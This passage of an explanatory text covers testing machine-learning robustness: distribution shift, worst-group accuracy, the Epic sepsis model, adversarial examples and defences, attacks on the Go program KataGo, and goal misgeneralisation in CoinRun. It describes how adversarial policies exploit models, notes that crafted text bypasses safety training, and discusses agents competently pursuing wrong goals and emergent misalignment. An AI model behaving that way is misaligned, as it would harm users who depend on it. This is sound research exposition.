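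Suppose a developer has 1,000 scans from each of ten hospitals. A random split puts scans from every hospital into both the training set and the test set, so recognising the hospital helps a model on both. If the developer trains on eight hospitals and tests on the other two, that shortcut stops working. Two hospitals are a small sample however many scans they supply, so the developer should repeat the test with other pairs held out. Developers can also split data by time. One test of satellite image classifiers uses training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018.

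Testers should also break results down by group and report the worst result as well as the average. Groups can be types of patient, languages, or combinations of animal and setting, such as cows on beaches. Chance alone can make one group look bad. If a model is 90% accurate on each of ten groups and the tester has 50 examples of each, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will be about 83% on average. Testing the lowest-scoring group again on new examples shows whether the weakness is real.

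When a model performs worse at a new hospital, the tester can't tell from the drop alone whether the scanner, the patients or the record-keeping caused it. To find out, the tester can change one feature of the input at a time and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The tester might remove the metal token from a scan given to the pneumonia classifier, or add a sentence with an irrelevant number to a mathematics problem, which should leave the answer the same.

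*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on models that control a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. During training, the models saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. The researchers then swapped the views. Their baseline model never completed the task it was told to do, but it scored 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1, for carrying out a task from the group it had previously seen from that angle. The camera angle rather than the instruction had determined the task, which a simple success rate would not have shown.

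Geirhos and colleagues list three conditions for a good test of this kind: a clear shift, a well-defined right answer, and difficulty for most current models. The third condition makes sense for researchers looking for weaknesses, but someone approving a system should also test changes that are likely to occur in use, even if most models handle them well.

### From the average to the worst group

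The Waterbirds data set shows how a model's high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

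An ordinary neural network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy in the test, but it scored only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers weighted each group in the average by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land made up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. If they were the worst group, their 40% error rate accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the 2.7% average error, and the average accuracy would still have been 96.6% if the network had misclassified all of them.

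Reweighting the groups, as with the spam filter, gives an estimate of overall accuracy at a site where half the photographs show waterbirds on land. If accuracy on the other groups combined stays at about 97.7%, overall accuracy falls to about 79%.

Such a calculation reveals the failure only if someone has thought of the right groups. If the researchers had divided the photographs by bird size, the results for each group might have looked acceptable. Grouping birds by whether their background is unusual works here because the network relied on the background, but people cannot always identify the feature a network uses. Some shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues describe are fine patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye.

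### A sepsis model at new hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), University of Michigan researchers compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and 7% involved sepsis.

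The Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings.

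Part of the disagreement was over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. A model that predicts billing codes well may still predict illness poorly. Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

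The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may also have contributed to its poor performance, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This resembles a shortcut, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to be much use.

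Epic released the second version in 2022, and each hospital system fine-tunes it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it using scores from live operation at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three sites. The new version beat the old one at all four systems, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

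The four health systems could not all use the same alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alert had to go off at a score of 14 out of 100 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

A higher AUC did not always mean that more alerts were correct, either. At MetroHealth in Ohio, the AUC was 0.92 and 20% of alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was only 0.85 but 26% of alerts were correct, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients tested. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, whom the researchers left out on Epic's advice. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

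### Whether better models are also more robust

It would be convenient if a better score on familiar data reliably meant a better score on unfamiliar data, and it often does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and shifted data, mostly images. They plotted the two accuracies on a stretched scale, using Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On many shifts the results lay close to a straight line:

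Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

For classifiers trained on the image collection CIFAR-10, the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in several tests on similar images from other sources. For satellite images, the figure was 98%. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, by a predictable amount. In a hypothetical case where a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on shifted data, and one with 99% gets 97%.

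The relationship was weak in some tests. One data set contains tissue samples from breast cancer patients, and the test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on samples from the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The relationship was also weak for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise to images, and for one version of a wildlife test.

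The tight lines are compatible with D'Amour's results. The lines come from comparing models of widely different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost identical familiar scores, so those scores could not explain why the copies performed differently when the data changed. A buyer also cannot assume that a new setting follows a line. Finding a and b requires testing several models in that setting on cases with known right answers, and anyone able to do that could test the model they plan to buy.

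Larger models usually score better on familiar data, but that may not make them less brittle. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examined 194 public models that match images with text, using ImageNet accuracy and two tests that score each model on the group it handles worst. In CelebA, the model identifies hair colour, and blond men are usually the hardest group. In UrbanCars, it decides whether a car is an urban or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object can point to the wrong answer.

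The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

| | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicted average accuracy well but had almost no relationship with performance on the hardest test. In 26 comparisons where only model size varied, larger models scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But the larger model did better in 12 of the UrbanCars comparisons and the smaller in 13, so the safer conclusion is that size made no reliable difference there.

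Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on larger and more carefully selected data tended to do better than otherwise similar models, but the evidence on data quality is less clear than their paper suggests. They attribute a 25-point gap on UrbanCars to careful selection of the training data, but they calculated it from averages over different sets of models, so other differences may explain part of it. Models trained on a second curated data set of similar size averaged 62.8%, hardly better than the 62.2% for a loosely filtered one. The largest model tested had 3.6 billion weights, so the result may not carry over to leading models, which have far more.

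Newer models still have trouble with unusual images. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to rewrite image captions by adding another object, changing a description or moving the scene. An image generator made pictures from the new captions, and an object detector checked that the original subject was still there. Accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and about 23% for models that answer questions about images.

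These figures overstate what a typical user would see, because the researchers kept the images that a weaker model found hardest. Some of the images are also odd, such as one of a dragonfly on a teacup among tiny planets. But models that were not used to select the images also had trouble with them, which suggests that different models share some weaknesses. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues likewise reported that leading general-purpose systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

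The robot models in Kim and colleagues' study show why a single robustness score is not enough. Two of them succeeded on about 95% of simulated tasks under the original conditions, but much less often after some changes to the scene:

| Success rate | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Changed background | 81.0% | 93.6% |
| Changed lighting | 69.0% | 76.8% |
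| Image noise | 21.2% | 49.9% |
| Changed camera | 1.8% | 10.4% |

A new background hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but a new camera position or setting made the model almost useless. A factory that can fix its camera in place could include a fixed camera in the robot's operational design domain. A household robot that moves around would need a model that works from new camera angles.

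### How well the remedies work

The most obvious remedy is more varied training data, which developers can collect or produce by altering existing examples. This helps, but not always enough. In the tissue test, Miller and colleagues found that strongly altering the training images greatly reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but did not remove them. Kim and colleagues gave a robot model extra training data with altered views and appearances, but its success rate still fell from 82.0% in the original scenes to an average of 38.2% in the changed ones. They then trained a model of the same design on the same data, but also taught it to separate the task from the scene's appearance. Its success rate fell only from 81.6% to 69.1%. This result is promising, but it comes from the method's inventors.

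If developers know which groups are at risk, they can train for the worst one directly. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while group-robust training minimises the largest group error:

minimise over w: max over groups g of L_g(w)

Here w is the set of model weights and L_g(w) is the model's average error on group g. During training, the algorithm gives more influence to groups with high errors. On its own, this barely helped on two of the three data sets that Sagawa and colleagues tried. Their networks could fit nearly every training example, so no group had a high training error for the algorithm to act on. The method worked much better when they ended training early or penalised large weights, which stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely.

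They then compared it with ordinary training and with a simpler method that samples every group equally often. In the third data set, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | 82.8% / 66.4% |
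| Equal sampling | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 81.2% / 64.8% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Whether the drop in average accuracy is acceptable depends on the use. For a medical system that serves every group of patients, a small drop may be justified if it avoids very poor accuracy for one group.

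Group-robust training requires someone to label every training example with its group, but labels based on a rough guess about the shortcut can still help a lot. On CelebA, the researchers defined the groups by whether the person wore lipstick instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the right groups and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same penalty on weights.

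Invariant risk minimisation tries to discover which features are reliable by comparing several environments, such as hospitals or countries. It looks for features h and a classifier w that together give a low total error, on the condition that w is the best classifier for those features in every environment e:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w, h), where w minimises R_e(w, h) for every e

R_e is the error in environment e. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass in one country and 70% in another. The best way to use grass as a clue differs between the two countries, so the method should reject it and rely on the cow's shape, which can be used the same way in both. If the figure were 95% in both countries, the method would have no basis for rejecting grass.

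Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. They argue that invariant learning needs labelled environments and relationships that carry over to new ones, while group-robust training protects only against shifts that someone has specified. They also argue that adjusting a model cannot supply information that was never in its data. For example, a model trained before a new medical guideline came out has to look the guideline up or refer the question to a person. The argument is theoretical, with no new experiments, but it identifies failures that none of these training methods can fix.

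## Searching for the worst inputs

In the tests described so far, a person chose the change, such as a new hospital or a different camera. A tester can also have a computer search for the input that causes the worst failure, which can reveal failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such an input, but a search guided by the model's responses may find one quickly.

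Most research of this kind looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. The search starts from an ordinary input x with the right answer y and looks for the small change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise over δ: ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As in the training formula, f_w is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and the largest size allowed is ε. For images, researchers usually measure size by the largest change to any one pixel value, or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They choose ε small enough that a person would still answer y.

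An ordinary test averages the penalty on x itself, while a worst-case test averages this maximum, and the two averages can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of ordinary test images wrong. It got 99% wrong when they altered each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, although people can still read the altered digits easily.

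Goodfellow and colleagues point out that such inputs are unlikely to occur by accident. They matter most where somebody gains from a wrong answer, as with spam or fraud. They are also evidence about how a system reaches its answers, even if nobody would attack it.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and gives one answer if the total is above zero and another if it is below. Someone who raises every input that has a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε, increases the total each time. If m is the average size of the weights, the total rises by

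ε · Σ|w_i| = ε · m · n

With 1,000 weights of average size 0.1, changing each input value by 0.01 moves the output by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. An input that scored −0.8 now scores 0.2 and gets the opposite answer, although no single value has changed noticeably. A photograph has many thousands of values, and the effect grows with the number of values unless the weights shrink to match.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights have size 0.1 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the output typically moves by about 0.03. The chance that it rises by at least 0.5 is less than one in 10^54. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin cite a similar result for two simple kinds of classifier, which tolerate random changes better than worst-case changes by a factor proportional to √n. A tester who adds random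 noise to a million images and sees no new errors therefore learns very little about the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are almost linear because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If so, changes to an input calculated as though the network were linear should fool it. In one test on handwritten digits, such changes made a network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

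The assumption is not strictly true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the direction of an adversarial change than in a random direction. But an inexact linear approximation can still point towards a damaging change, so the explanation is still useful for understanding why small changes add up.

On this account, the altered pixels need not mean anything. The model adds up thousands of differences that nobody can see, so two images that look the same can produce different outputs, contrary to what people assume. Thinking of the model as a weighted sum would help a tester anticipate this failure more than looking closely at the pictures, which would not help.

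### Features that people do not perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these invisible patterns do carry information. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a model could calculate from an input. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

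A feature is robust if its average correlation with the correct answer stays positive even after the worst allowed change to every input. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the answer in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can reverse that correlation.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

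A small part of that accuracy could have come from traces of visible features, so a second version of the experiment is more convincing. Every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled as ships. A network that learned from visible shapes would then get ordinary photographs wrong. Accuracy on these was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds in ordinary photographs.

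These patterns continue to predict the answer in new photographs from the same source, so a model that uses them scores better on a held-out test. This distinguishes them from shortcuts in the previous section such as the metal token on an X-ray, which stops being informative at a new hospital. Networks trained separately also tend to learn similar patterns, which would explain why an image that fools one network often fools another.

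The account doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed adversarial examples that use no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Both kinds of adversarial example probably exist, and the arithmetic of small changes is compatible with both. The arithmetic explains how a tiny alteration can have a large effect, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why training would give weight to those features.

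If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, people go wrong by assuming that the model has learned the concept they have in mind. The account by Ilyas and colleagues implies that people also lack some of the concepts they would need to understand the model. A faithful explanation of why a model labels a picture "dog" would then have to include not only ears and tails but also patterns nobody can see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models rely on such patterns.

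*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem. For now, though, a tester who lists every visible clue in an image cannot assume the list is complete.

### Training against the worst case

The standard defence, adversarial training, puts the search for the worst change inside the training objective:

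minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

This resembles group-robust training, but it focuses on the worst small change to each input instead of the worst group. In each round, the algorithm searches for changes to a batch of training images that increase the current model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Each adjustment changes the model's weak points, so the algorithm has to search again. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation.

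Goodfellow and colleagues found that a simple form of adversarial training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers, so a user could not have relied on its confidence to spot errors.

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three tests and, for comparison, the best accuracy of any model not trained to resist attacks.

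| Test, with the largest change to a pixel value | Robust model, unaltered images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024. Some of the difference between robust and ordinary models comes from their designs, but when Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The scores under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack might find changes that these four attacks missed.

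Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far larger models and more data could raise the CIFAR-10 score. Their projections level off at about 90%, and getting there would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original class. For those images, ε was too large, because the definition of an adversarial example assumes that the right answer stays the same. The best model scores about 75%, which is about 15 points below human performance.

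There may also be mathematical limits on robustness. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, and the right answer depends on which side of the equator a point lies. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of points are within 0.1 of the equatorial plane, so a small shift in almost any input can change the answer of even a perfect classifier. But the shift also changes the right answer, and real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. The example is a reason to doubt that complete robustness is possible for every kind of data, but it does not explain why models fail on images that people still recognise.

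Adversarial training can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analysed simple classifiers that could use either a reliable feature or a shortcut. Training on adversarially altered data often increased reliance on the shortcut, but could reduce it when the shortcut was only moderately correlated with the answer or the reliable feature was easy to learn. Although the evidence comes from theory and artificial data, it is a good reason to repeat the tests on new hospitals and rare groups after adversarial training.

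### A guarantee within a fixed distance

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a guarantee that covers every attack up to a certain size. The method makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

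Let p_A be the probability that the model gives the top answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most likely answer. The combined system's answer cannot change as long as the total change to the input, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the previous section. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

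The proof asks how badly the model could behave, given only that it gives the top answer to 99% of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. With two possible answers, the worst case is a model whose answer changes at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the probability of the top answer after a shift of size s is

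Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ)

For s = 1, this is about 63%, so the original answer still wins the vote. The figure falls to 50% at s = 1.16. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so it applies even to a network that nobody understands.

The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can also have a large radius. It also covers only changes that are small by this measure. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by a single step, which nobody would notice, gives a total change of about 1.52 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. That is outside the radius of 1.16, and almost any change of camera angle or lighting is outside it too. The method does not apply directly to text, because numerical noise cannot be added to a word.

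The probabilities are also estimates. If the model gives the same answer on all 100 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above about 0.933. For σ = 0.5, that reduces the radius from 1.16 to 0.75. Testing more copies can give a larger radius but takes more computing time.

Finally, the noise makes images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a system with σ = 0.5 classified 57% of images correctly, but its answers were both correct and guaranteed up to a radius of 1 for only 37%. For a radius of 2, the figure was 19%.

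### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is a favourable case for testing whether these problems disappear in a system that is good enough at its task. Go programs play far better than people, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights, and it had to play legal moves.

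The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

They trained another attacker against the corrected program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround the group with a ring, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo had many chances to save the ring but didn't take them. For most of a typical game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the attacker captured the ring.

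This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, so its wins against KataGo are evidence of a specific weakness, not of greater skill. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and used the same strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other people used the strategy against other leading programs.

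KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later research. Rings of this kind are rare when the program plays itself, and fights around them can take an enormous number of forms, so the training games contain too few examples. What the program learns about ordinary groups of stones doesn't carry over well enough to make up for this. If this is right, the ring is an out-of-distribution input that an opponent can create deliberately.

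### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions involving rings. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against the improved program. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still using rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. They trained new attackers against each defended program and measured how often the attackers won when the program searched 65,536 positions per move:

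| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender in turn | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

After nine rounds of the second defence, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It won only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. The ninth attacker still won 42% at the highest setting in the table, but training it took 26% of the computing power used for the program.

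For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost to attacks that used rings, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers now suspect that training against an identical opponent contributes to the weakness, but they have not tested this.

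They also found a new weakness that did not involve rings. One attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move against the December 2023 network, which had been trained on ring positions. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. KataGo's developer examined the network and found that its predictions did not depend on which version of the rule was in force. The rule almost never affects the right move, so training had done little to make the network account for it.

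Researchers have since used the original ring attacker to test other programs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses it to examine how well a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs handles information from across the board. However, a good result against a fixed attacker is weak evidence of robustness, because Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack was easy to defend against, but that defences failed when an attacker could adapt to them. A tester should therefore ask whether anyone has trained a new attack against the final version of a system, and how much effort they put into it.

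The Go studies show that very high average ability does not guarantee robustness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary use had apparently not revealed a mistake that a beginner can learn to avoid. Once the search had found the failure, people could use the concept of a surrounded group to describe it and reproduce it by hand. It is less clear whether they could have foreseen it.

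These results don't show that every highly capable system has a weakness that can be found with so little computing power. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their ring attacker needed 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. But Go has advantages that most applications lack, including a small set of legal moves and a clear definition of winning. Language models accept almost any input, and crafted text can bypass their safety training.

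A game or a conversation has no obvious ε, so Tseng and colleagues propose three other measures of robustness: whether a system makes disastrous mistakes that a person would not, how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker, and how well the system overcomes its weaknesses when it has more time to think. All three could apply to an AI agent with access to an inbox, although the first depends on people recognising disastrous mistakes.

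## Testing whether learned goals and rules carry over to new situations

KataGo lost to the ring attack because its skill at Go did not extend to the positions the attack creates. A system can also stay competent in a new situation but pursue a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation.

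Incompetence and goal misgeneralisation call for different remedies. An email agent that can't work out how to archive a message is a nuisance, but a capable one that has learned to aim for an empty inbox could do a lot of damage by deleting messages the user needs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that making a system better at predicting the effects of its actions should reduce incompetence, but may make goal misgeneralisation worse because the system then plans better for the wrong goal.

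### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

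The training reward could not have prevented this. Let R be the real reward, for reaching the coin, and R′ an imaginary one for reaching the end of the level. In every training level, an agent earns both or neither, so for any weights w

average of R in training = average of R′ in training

Training therefore does not distinguish between the two goals, and more examples of the same kind would not help, as with the pictures of stars and moons. The agent's goal then depends on which of the two is easier to learn with that network and training method, and moving right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, applied to goals.

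A few different levels can be enough for training to favour the intended goal over another that earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often. If an agent that ignores the coin touches it by accident in half of those levels, it loses the reward in only 1% of all levels, but that is still enough to affect training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety, and an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Developers therefore have to test whether a little variety is enough.

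A success rate alone can make the problem look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the difference may come only from avoiding hazards better. Testers need such a baseline, and they should record where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds.

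Testers can also easily name the wrong goal. The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them. Two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even "it wants to go right" only summarises the agent's behaviour.

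Langosco and colleagues' formal definition avoids guessing at one particular goal. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d)

The agent explanation averages over the goals that the system might be pursuing, and the device explanation averages over fixed routines that pursue no goal. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but the agent explanation fits the behaviour better than the device explanation. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had about a 7% probability. The calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds, but a tester can still consider whether a failure looks like confusion or like competent pursuit of a different goal.

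### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

The reward in CoinRun was correct but ambiguous, whereas emergent misalignment starts with training a model on a narrow bad behaviour. The model then behaves badly across unrelated subjects as well. What it learned carries over too much, unlike in most generalisation failures, where it carries over too little.

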